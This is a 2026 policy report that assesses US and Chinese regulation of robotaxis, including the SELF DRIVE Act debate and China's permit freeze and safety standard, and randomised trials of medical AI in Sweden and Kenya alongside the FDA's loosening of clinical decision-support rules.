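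Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, Lars Moravy, warned more broadly in *Testimony of Lars Moravy* (2026) that if the United States did not lead, China would become the dominant manufacturer of transport for the century. The committee's chairman, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, agreed that inaction would drive the technology abroad. "We'll simply push it elsewhere," he said, according to the transcript in Hearing Database's *Hearings to examine the future of self-driving cars* (2026).

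The argument is weakest where it links American state rules to market share overseas. Peña also supported a Commerce Department rule that bans Chinese driving software from the United States, starting in 2026. Under that rule, a Chinese company cannot take Waymo's customers in Phoenix, however slowly Congress moves. The competition is for customers in other countries, where American state law doesn't apply. A larger home market could plausibly still help American companies abroad by giving them revenue and experience, but neither executive estimated how much difference a federal law would make.

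The industry's growth also casts doubt on the claim that the existing rules are holding it back badly. Jeff Farrah, head of the industry's trade association, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *Pass the BUILD America 250 Act* (2026) that companies had driven more than 360 million driverless miles on American roads, 2.5 times the figure a year earlier, and that 26 states, with 58 per cent of the population, had authorised the vehicles. He cited these figures in support of a federal law, but they also show how fast companies can expand without one. State rules do close some markets. According to Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills*, the Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, helped defeat bills to allow driverless vehicles in six states in 2026. A federal law that overrode state rules would probably make the most difference in such places.

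Moravy also compared a national law for driverless cars with the creation of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1958, which he credited with helping America lead the world in aviation. The comparison supports stricter regulation than the House bill offered, because the FAA approves a new aircraft design before it carries passengers, while the SELF DRIVE Act would let manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Cantwell, who had followed Boeing's safety failures closely, used aviation to argue that a safety case cannot replace strong oversight.

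### What the critics answered

Few critics denied that China was a threat. Most objected to who would bear the burdens of the bill or who would lose control.

Smith challenged the claim that caution about driverless cars is to blame for deaths on American roads. His *Opening Statement of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026) said that driving in the United States is twice as deadly as in Canada or Australia, and that as a South Carolinian he is ten times more likely to die in a crash than his friends in Britain. None of those countries achieved its lower death rate with robotaxis. The comparison shows that a government that wants to prevent deaths quickly has other ways it could start using now, though it doesn't show that robotaxis would fail to save lives in America.

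Liability worried members of both parties. Waymo's terms of service require riders to settle disputes through binding arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case, and Cantwell said she would not allow that practice to spread to cars. The Ohio Republican Bernie Moreno raised the same concern. Peña and Moravy replied that their companies would accept legal responsibility when their hardware or software failed, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing*. Supporters of the bill suspect that opponents have financial motives. *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* (Carney, 2026) blames lawyers who profit from crashes, and Cruz made a similar charge against some insurers. Both groups have money at stake, but so do the companies, and an injured passenger's right to sue is worth deciding on its merits.

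Moreno also observed that Waymo charges about as much as Uber without paying drivers. When the Pennsylvania Democrat John Fetterman asked what would happen to truck drivers, Farrah said that anyone driving a truck today would be able to retire as a truck driver. On behalf of transport unions in the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, Regan (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, called for a federal law, but one that would keep a qualified operator on every public transport vehicle. The Teamsters asked for binding rules in place of self-certification.

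Some critics used the fear of China against the companies. Moreno questioned Waymo's purchase of Chinese vehicles, and Peña answered that the parts concerned were not connected to outside networks. The Teamsters, who were fighting Waymo in the states, cited China as a rival, as Waymo did. The union backed a bill by Moreno and the Michigan Democrat Elissa Slotkin to ban connected vehicles made in China, including driverless ones, arguing that China wanted to undercut American workers.

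Cities had more practical complaints. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the city took its concerns to Congress after robotaxis malfunctioned in a power cut and the Fourth of July brought traffic jams. Its leaders supported local congressman Kevin Mullin's bill to set national standards for how driverless cars behave around emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). The city was therefore willing to accept federal rules, at least when they would protect its emergency crews.

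### Three votes on competing with China

The argument had changed little since the "Beating China" hearing of 26 July 2023 (House Energy and Commerce Democrats, *Hearing on "Self-Driving Vehicle Legislative Framework*, 2023). At that hearing, Dingell described Michigan as leading a driverless-car revolution. By 10 February 2026 she was more worried, and said that every day of delay let China and other rivals "pull further ahead" (Dingell, *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, 2026). She had already withdrawn her sponsorship of the SELF DRIVE Act, and she voted against it that day.

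The subcommittee still approved the bill by one vote, and Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* describes a split along party lines. Two other bills related to competition with China did far better that spring.

| Bill | Main provision on driverless or Chinese vehicles | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act | Lets manufacturers certify their own safety cases and overrides state bans | 12–11, subcommittee, 10 February |
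| Motor Vehicle Modernization Act | Bans imports from carmakers that a foreign adversary controls | 48–1, full committee, 21 May |
| BUILD America 250 Act | Creates a national standard for driverless trucks | 62–2, full committee, 22 May |

Banning Chinese vehicles was the easiest way to act on the fear of Chinese competition. One company's gain in market share is another's loss, and a ban protects American companies' share at home without requiring them to deploy anything faster or any American driver to lose a job. Even the single vote against the Modernization Act came from a dispute about car repairs, according to Legis1.

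The trucking provisions are a better test, because they do speed up deployment. Their supporters also cited China, but made concessions that the SELF DRIVE Act lacked. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) list them in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*. The Transportation Department would have two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show that their trucks are at least as safe as those with human drivers. Any truck carrying placarded hazardous materials, and any vehicle carrying mainly children, would need a human operator on board. Remote drivers would need commercial qualifications and would have to work in the United States, and their monitoring hours would count towards the legal limit on driving time. Unions would have seats on the committee that advises on further rules, and a grant programme would help train workers.

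The trucking bill also overrides state law, but only by extending the existing federal override on truck safety to driverless trucks. Members of Congress may therefore accept federal control more readily where states would give up less authority.

Fear of China doesn't seem to have decided these votes, or the SELF DRIVE Act should have done about as well as the trucking provisions. The concessions on jobs and safety probably explain part of the difference, but they can't explain all of it, because the trucking provisions were a small part of a $580 billion bill for roads and public transport that most members wanted anyway. The 12–11 vote was also early, and Smart Cities Dive reports that Dingell still expected an agreement between the parties. Opponents objected mainly to the override and to weak reporting requirements, both of which negotiators could change.

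The 2017 result supports the same conclusion. Support in the House has since fallen from unanimity to a one-vote margin, while alarm about China has grown. Much else has also changed, including the arrival of robotaxis in several cities, but the argument from China has at least not been strong enough to overcome the objections.

### The bills and the regulators in late 2026

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026) lists the 16 bills that the full committee approved in May, and the SELF DRIVE Act is not among them. In June the committee's leaders still hoped to attach the act to the transport bill, according to Peters and colleagues, but the parties had not agreed on a text.

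The transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, also ran late. Congress extended the existing law until 11 December (Wilson, 2026, *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*), and in November the Democrats won control of the House. By the middle of that month the bill had not become law, and campaigners were urging Democrats to abandon it, partly because they feared a rapid rollout of untested driverless vehicles. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the House transport committee, replied that he would not start from scratch (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). Larsen helped to write the bill, so its trucking provisions have a fair chance of surviving. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill must start again in the next Congress.

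Regulators can relax vehicle standards without waiting for Congress. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the Transportation Department has proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA said the agency would "absolutely" consider no longer requiring steering wheels in driverless cars, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026). These changes would give Waymo one of the things it asked the Senate for, but California could still suspend the company's permits.

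The administration was drafting safety requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road as well as removing rules, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported a week after the remark about steering wheels. That same month, China, the rival that supposedly leaves no time for such caution, was moving a mandatory national safety standard for automated driving through its approval process, according to Huang (2026) in *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard*.

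## Robotaxis in China: fast growth and tighter safety rules

Waymo's Chinese rivals receive heavy state support, as the company told the Senate. But in April 2026 the Chinese government stopped issuing new robotaxi permits after a mass breakdown in Wuhan, and in July it adopted a binding safety standard that requires more of manufacturers than the SELF DRIVE Act would.

### City permits and industrial policy

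China has no national law written for driverless cars, though a draft is before the legislature. Cities issue permits under national guidelines from 2021, and companies move up in stages. Draft rules from the Xiamen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology, *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）*, set out three stages. A company first tests its driving system on designated public roads. In "demonstration application", its vehicles carry people or goods on a trial basis, and in "demonstration operation" they do so commercially. The city's industry bureau coordinates the process, the transport bureau oversees the paid services, and the traffic police issue temporary number plates and deal with crashes.

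The electric carmaker Xpeng reached the last of these stages in October 2026, when it received permission to operate throughout Guangzhou, according to Monika's *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou* (2026). The company may now charge passengers. China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) describes the licence as a final major test before regulators approve full commercial service.

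City governments promote the industry as well as regulate it. Shanghai's January 2026 plan, *上海高级别自动驾驶引领区“模速智行”行动计划* (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, 2026), aims to turn innovation in automated driving into industrial competitiveness. By 2027, the city wants automated vehicles to have carried more than 6 million passengers and over 5,000 kilometres of road to be open to them. It had already met the road target by the end of 2025, when it had 5,239 kilometres of open test roads across about a third of its area, according to *Shanghai strengthens intelligent connected vehicle development* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026).

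Beijing concentrates its trials in a zone in the suburb of Yizhuang. More than 1,500 vehicles have driven over 70 million kilometres (about 43 million miles) in tests there, according to *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. That is less than a sixth of the distance Waymo has driven without a human driver. Many of the vehicles are not taxis, because the zone tests eight kinds of vehicle, including delivery vans, minibuses and street sweepers. Global Times calls this "safe testing" but gives no crash count, so the distance shows how much testing has taken place but not how safe it was.

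Mobility Global's *Mainland China issues more than 20,000 intelligent connected vehicle test licenses* reports 57,000 kilometres of open roads and 220 million kilometres of testing nationwide. It attributes these totals to 2026 alone, but they more likely built up over several years.

### Who leads in deployment

Baidu, the internet company behind the Apollo Go service, competes with two specialist firms, Pony.ai and WeRide. Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) reports that Pony.ai had more than 1,700 robotaxis by 24 May 2026 and had raised its target for the year from 3,000 to 3,500. WeRide had about 1,000 in China at the end of April. Baidu does not disclose its fleet size, but customers placed 3.2 million orders with Apollo Go in the first quarter, 120 per cent more than a year earlier. A Bloomberg report in The Star, *China suspends autonomous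 driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), put Baidu's fleet at hundreds of cars in more than a dozen cities and said that neither Pony.ai nor WeRide had yet made a profit.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank that studies technological rivalry with China, publishes a scorecard comparing the two countries. For autonomous vehicles, its analysts give the United States an edge in "Innovation Leadership" but place it behind in every other category, and they conclude that China has a definite lead in deployment and adoption. Their reasons are that China makes most of the world's components, deploys cars at a fraction of the American cost and allows testing on a larger scale. They also say that inconsistent state policies hold the United States back.

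The point about cost is well supported. In The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), Bloomberg also attributes the Chinese companies' low costs to a mature supply chain for electric vehicles. Because this advantage comes from manufacturing, looser American road rules would do little to remove it.

Who leads in robotaxi deployment depends on whether one counts by country or by company. Pony.ai and WeRide together had about 2,700 cars in the spring, and Baidu's fleet probably brought the Chinese total somewhat above Waymo's roughly 3,000. But Waymo was still the largest single operator. Naming a leader in each category also does not show how large the lead is, and a lead in adoption is not evidence that the cars are safe.

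SCSP's regulatory explanation is the least convincing, because China also has a patchwork of local rules. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, an online guide, lists separate measures for Shanghai, Chongqing, Xinjiang, Jiangmen and individual districts of Shenzhen, though its compiler used language models and warns that it is not authoritative. If Chinese companies can expand under so many local rules, inconsistency alone cannot be what holds American companies back. Local governments' attitudes may matter more. A Chinese city that has made robotaxis part of its industrial plan has more reason to grant permits than a sceptical American state does.

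### The Wuhan breakdown and the permit freeze

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go cars stopped at once in Wuhan. Some stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours, according to Fortune (2026). Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that other vehicles rear-ended each other behind the stranded taxis, and that passengers could not reach customer service while the app still showed their trips as normal. Police reported no injuries and provisionally blamed a system malfunction. By late July, neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause.

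Crash rates are a poor guide to this kind of failure. Unlike human drivers' mistakes, which happen one at a time, a fault in shared software or communications can stop a whole fleet at once. A company could have an excellent crash record per mile until that happens.

Three ministries responded on 14 April by ordering nationwide self-inspections and closer supervision of testing. Xinhua's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) reported these orders but did not mention a freeze on permits. Two weeks later Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that regulators had stopped issuing new licences. It said that companies could not add robotaxis, start new tests or enter new cities, and that Baidu's Wuhan service was suspended. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after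 Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Caixin, a Chinese business publication, also described a regulatory pause in May, which makes the freeze hard to doubt even though the ministries did not confirm it.

The pause on permits lasted about three months. Bloomberg's sources said the industry-wide review ended in late June, and by 24 July some cities had gradually begun issuing permits again. One of the first went to the driving-software company Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. Since early July, Wuhan residents had been posting videos of Apollo Go cars back on the streets, some with safety drivers inside.

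The industry kept growing despite the freeze. Pony.ai added about 250 cars in the two months to 24 May, and WeRide added about 200 between late March and the end of April. Part of this growth came before the freeze, and some of the cars probably already had permits, but local officials may also have applied the order loosely. On 25 May, while the freeze was in force, Shenzhen's legislators revised the city's vehicle law to clear the way for citywide driverless taxis from 1 July, according to Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026).

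Regulators had frozen approvals once before, because of public anger over jobs rather than safety. In 2024, Wuhan residents protested that Apollo Go would put taxi drivers out of work. Late that year, despite competition with the United States, regulators stopped approving permits for several months. They resumed in early 2025.

### Binding rules for driver assistance and driverless cars

Far more people in China use driver assistance than ride in robotaxis. Engineers grade driving automation by level. At Level 2, the car helps with steering and speed, but the human remains the driver. At Level 3, the car drives itself under some conditions, and the human must be ready to take over. A Level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, needs no human driver in the conditions it was designed for.

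In March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7, an electric car with driver assistance, crashed and killed three people. The authorities responded by restricting how carmakers could advertise these systems and update their software. In July 2026 the industry ministry again told carmakers not to exaggerate and to assess the safety of their systems, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *工业和信息化部部署开展汽车产品安全风险隐患排查* (2026). By then about 70 per cent of new passenger cars in China had Level 2 functions. A mandatory standard for these functions takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers data recording, user instructions and training, and the safety guarantees required from manufacturers, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

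The ministry announced the standard for Levels 3 and 4, GB 44721-2026, a month later, on 4 August, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to People's Daily's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). It replaces a voluntary 2024 standard. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, from a European standards office in China, says a driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. Inspectors review the manufacturer's safety management and audit its safety file, and a third party then tests the system in simulation, on a track and on the road. The ministry will enforce these requirements when it decides whether to approve a model for sale. CNA's *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that the rules include a mandatory deactivation override.

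Under the SELF DRIVE Act, by contrast, manufacturers would certify their own safety cases. China's benchmark is also stricter than the one in Waymo's comparisons, which is the average human driver. But it is hard to check whether a car meets China's benchmark, because RAND calculated that companies cannot drive far enough before release to prove a car safe. Inspectors will have to rely on how the car handles selected scenarios and on the quality of the company's documentation.

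Local rules have tightened as well. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* describes measures in force in Shanghai since 30 October 2026, which seem to be a response to events in Wuhan. When a driverless test or demonstration vehicle breaks down, the company's staff must reach it within 15 minutes. The company must also have one remote safety officer per vehicle by default, though with approval one officer may watch up to three. This limits savings on drivers' wages, which are much of the commercial reason for robotaxis. The company saves little with one officer per vehicle, and at most two thirds of wages with one for every three.

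The same guide summarises the draft national law, which had its first reading in August. If an automated car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, the manufacturer or importer would have to answer for it unless it could prove that the driving system was not responsible. The authorities could suspend or ban a system that endangered road users.

### Chinese companies in the Gulf and Europe

A US rule keeps Chinese driving software out of the American market, so Chinese and American companies compete mainly elsewhere, starting with the Gulf. Baidu offers fully driverless rides in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, where it resumed service after an interruption, according to S&P Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go resumes driverless ride-hailing in Dubai and Abu Dhabi*.

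Europe has been slower, partly because countries have had different rules and required a safety driver on board. In June 2026, China Daily's *Europe gives green light to driverless cars* reported that 17 European countries, including France, Germany and Italy, had signed a joint declaration on a common framework for testing. The declaration does not license any commercial service, but Chinese companies have been getting national and city approvals one by one.

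| Place | Chinese company | Partner | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zagreb | Pony.ai | Uber | Commercial service from April |
| London | Baidu | Uber and Lyft | Road tests from July |
| Germany | Momenta | None named | Nationwide permit for Level 4 tests, July |
| Denmark | WeRide | GreenMobility | Entry announced in August |
| Manchester | Pony.ai | Uber and Verne | Expansion announced in October |

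Companies gain market share at one another's expense, but in most of these ventures the gains and losses do not split along national lines. TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026) describes how Baidu began testing with FREENOW, a European ride-hailing platform that Lyft owns. In Manchester, Pony.ai supplies the driving system, Verne runs the cars and Uber finds the passengers, so a Chinese success would also bring money to an American company. Waymo, an American competitor that also wants to expand abroad, would lose from the same success.

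Chinese companies still face obstacles in Europe. A Pony.ai vice-president told Global Times that strict data rules raise the cost of entry and that moving from trials to commercial service remains difficult.

### Caution in the middle of a race

The simplest interpretation of events in 2026 is that China slowed its robotaxis for safety. Regulators held back an entire industry because of a breakdown in which police reported no injuries. California treated Cruise more harshly but left Waymo free to expand, whereas the Chinese freeze applied to competitors whose cars had kept running. The freeze is hard to reconcile with the view that competition prevents a country from being cautious.

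A second interpretation is that the safety rules are meant to speed growth. SESEC expects the national standard to raise costs for unprepared companies but give the rest the certainty they need to deploy faster, and suppliers told Huang much the same. In September, nine agencies issued a five-year plan for the car industry. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the plan calls for large-scale use of automated vehicles by 2030 and for them to be substantially safer than human drivers. The standard should also help exporters. SESEC says it aligns with a United Nations regulation adopted in June 2026, on which China led the work, and companies that have passed third-party tests in China can show the results to foreign regulators, such as those in Madrid.

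Each interpretation is probably right about some of the measures. The standard grew out of a 2024 recommendation, so the government was already moving towards national rules before the Wuhan breakdown. The standard's main effect may well be to help the larger companies expand. The freeze and Shanghai's staffing rules are better evidence of caution, since they raise companies' costs or delay them and offer little in return.

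Waymo carries no passengers in Chinese cities, so a freeze there could not give it any Chinese customers. Baidu started testing in London within a month of its cars' return to the streets of Wuhan. Global Times cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the world's robotaxi fleet will grow from about 7,000 in 2025 to a million in 2030. If that is even roughly right, nearly all of the market is still to be won, and a three-month delay gives up very little of it. The freeze therefore shows that a country in a race can still be cautious, but not that China would accept a delay long enough to lose the lead.

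The United States did not use the freeze to pull ahead, though a government in a prisoner's dilemma would be expected to. Congress passed no driverless-car law during the freeze, and federal regulators were drafting new safety rules while considering relaxing old ones. In November, weeks after Xpeng got its permit for Guangzhou, a California regulator barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped its freeway rides nationwide, according to CNA's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026).

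That same month, despite their rivalry, China and the United States joined with four other countries and the European Union to ask a UN forum for authority to develop the international rules on automated driving further, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. This is only a request, and neither country gives up any market by making it.

Officials in both countries probably acted because stalled or dangerous robotaxis block local roads and anger residents, regardless of what the other country was doing. Their actions don't prove that the two governments are in a trust dilemma, in which each holds back because the other does. Beijing never confirmed its freeze, and there is no sign that California's regulators were considering China.

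## AI in clinics: trial results and faster approval

Researchers can test medical AI more rigorously than robotaxis, because they can randomly assign patients or clinicians to groups with and without it. In Sweden, AI helped radiologists find more breast cancers with far less reading of scans. In Kenya, an AI tool that advised clinicians improved their recorded decisions, but researchers could not show that patients recovered better. The United States has since loosened its rules mainly for software that advises clinicians, like the tool tested in Kenya.

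### Breast screening in Sweden

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists independently read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could take over part of that work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software assigned each scan to either one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas.

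Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson reported the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the first row come from an expert position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
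| Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

According to the position paper, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent, from two readings per scan to about 1.1.

The trial's main purpose was to check the second row, interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last one. The researchers wanted to show that AI would not raise their number by more than 20 per cent, and the result met that limit narrowly. The best estimate is a 12 per cent reduction, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and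 advanced breast cancers*, on the news site ecancer, presents the 12 per cent reduction as established, which is more than the trial can support.

With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates imply that radiologists using AI found roughly 75 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones would not have come to light within two years. Some would have become dangerous later, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. The position paper favours the first explanation because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, but only longer follow-up can show whether fewer women die.

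### An AI adviser in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with about four years of training rather than a doctor. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check the clinician's notes during the visit. It shows a green tick if it detects no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red alert for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but makes every final decision.

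*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits made after Penda randomly gave about half its clinicians the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had used it, rated 5,666 of the visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The paper's figures imply that they made diagnostic errors in about 29 per cent of visits, compared with 35 per cent for clinicians without the tool, and treatment errors in about 49 per cent, compared with 57 per cent.

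These are large improvements, but the physicians could judge only what the clinicians had written down. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and errors in taking the patient's history fell the most, by 32 per cent. Some of the measured improvement may therefore reflect better record-keeping. The physicians also agreed only modestly about what counted as an error. OpenAI funded the study, and its staff helped to analyse it.

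When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 per cent of the others. The gap could easily be due to chance, and about 60 per cent of patients gave no answer.

In June 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported a second trial at the same clinics in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, fewer than the first, but followed them more closely, tracking nearly all of them for 14 days. Experts judged that treatment had failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other group.

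Clinicians without AI did slightly better on those raw rates, but the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic supplied 23 per cent of the AI group's patients and only 9 per cent of the comparison group's. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that AI prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, though a small one is quite possible. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on hospital admissions and deaths.

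Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92 per cent of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only a fifth of these cases, and the experts considered the clinician's choice to follow or ignore it unjustified in 72 per cent. Following the advice can matter a great deal to one family even if it barely changes the average outcome. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool led her to catch a baby's suspected heart defect that she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the defect.

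In the first study's opening month, treatment errors were only 4 per cent lower in the AI group, a difference that chance could explain. Penda then made the software faster, coached its staff and showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved. The reduction grew to 13 per cent with the same underlying model. Korom and colleagues, several of whom work for OpenAI, concluded that the main bottleneck in health AI was now putting models into practice rather than improving them. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4o and might give better advice, but better advice would not help much if clinicians still ignored it.

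### What happens to doctors' skills

Colonoscopy gives a reason to worry that clinicians who use AI may lose skills. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and software can highlight possible ones on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined how experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed with the software off. It compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after.

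The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of about a fifth that is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the patients were not randomly assigned, so changes in who came for the procedure or in how busy the doctors were could explain some of the fall. The finding matters most where doctors use AI only on some days or where the system can fail.

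Clinicians in Kenya seem to have learned from AI Consult. Over the first study, the share of visits in which its first check produced a red alert fell from 45 to 35 per cent in the group that could see the alerts, but stayed between 45 and 50 per cent in the other group. Timing may explain the difference from colonoscopy software. AI Consult comments after a clinician has written something down, so the clinician must think first, whereas colonoscopy software points to a growth while the doctor is still looking for it.

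Even when the software is on, its value to patients is uncertain. Randomised trials found that it helped doctors detect more adenomas. However, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a Norwegian study, notes that more recent studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on this effect. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review, reports that doctors using AI removed 39 per cent more hyperplastic polyps, and removing many of these probably did not help prevent cancer. Researchers do not yet know whether the software reduces deaths.

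### Shortages, costs and chatbots

Clinics have strong reasons to adopt these tools without waiting for better evidence. The World Health Organization projects a worldwide shortfall of 11 million health workers by 2030, mostly in poorer countries. Agweyu and colleagues point out that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. A clinical officer in Nairobi often has no senior colleague to ask, and so may get no advice at all without AI.

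Rich countries have narrower shortages. Screening programmes lack radiologists, and recent guidelines that extend screening to women in their forties and early seventies will add to the work, according to a German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Jessie Gommers, MASAI's lead author, told AJMC that AI could free radiologists for other tasks, which might shorten waiting times. The trial did not test this, and it would depend on hospitals using the saved hours for waiting patients. A hospital under financial pressure might cut posts instead.

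The R Street Institute's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* cites an estimate that widespread use of existing AI could save 5 to 10 per cent of American health spending, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year. Results from Kenya are more modest and somewhat mixed. In the 2026 trial, the AI cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. In the 2025 study, however, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI and 13 minutes without it, and a clinician's time costs far more than the software.

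Patients are also consulting AI without waiting for clinics to adopt it. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said that more than 230 million people a week already asked ChatGPT about health. If a regulator delays a tool's use in clinics, many patients will still get advice from AI, but with no clinician to check it. The libertarian Cato Institute argues that the rules should reflect how widely Americans already use AI for health, and proposes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, relax enforcement for companies that disclose more to it.

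### What the FDA no longer reviews

On 6 January 2026 the FDA reissued its guidance on clinical decision-support software, meaning programs that help a professional diagnose or treat a patient. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, such software escapes regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
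3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the professional need not rely mainly on the software.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the third condition strictly, exempting only software that offered a list of options. Critics said this made developers invent alternatives even where clinical guidelines pointed to a single best treatment, according to the law firm Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). The agency now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is "clinically appropriate". It gives examples but does not define the phrase, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes.

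The FDA still oversees software that reads scans and software that predicts emergencies, such as a heart attack, in the next 24 hours. A sepsis predictor like Epic's would probably still fall under its review. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its existing policies also still cover device software that patients use themselves.

The line between exempt and regulated software fits the trial evidence badly. Programs that read mammograms need FDA review because they analyse images, even though a large randomised trial supports their use. A program like AI Consult, which reads notes and advises a professional, could probably qualify for the exemption, although two studies failed to show that patients did better with it. The distinction has a sensible basis, since a professional can check a suggested antibiotic against the patient's notes more easily than a judgement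 about an X-ray. But the Kenyan clinicians were poor at deciding when to follow the software. American doctors train for much longer and may do better, but the exemption does not require anyone to test this.

The new guidance also drops the 2022 text's discussion of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The FDA published the new guidance without asking for public comment, and Arnold & Porter think opponents might challenge it in court for that reason. The next day the agency withdrew separate guidance on how to evaluate medical software clinically, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*. STAT's opinion piece *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* predicts that many generative AI tools will reach clinics without the FDA approval they would probably have needed under the old policy.

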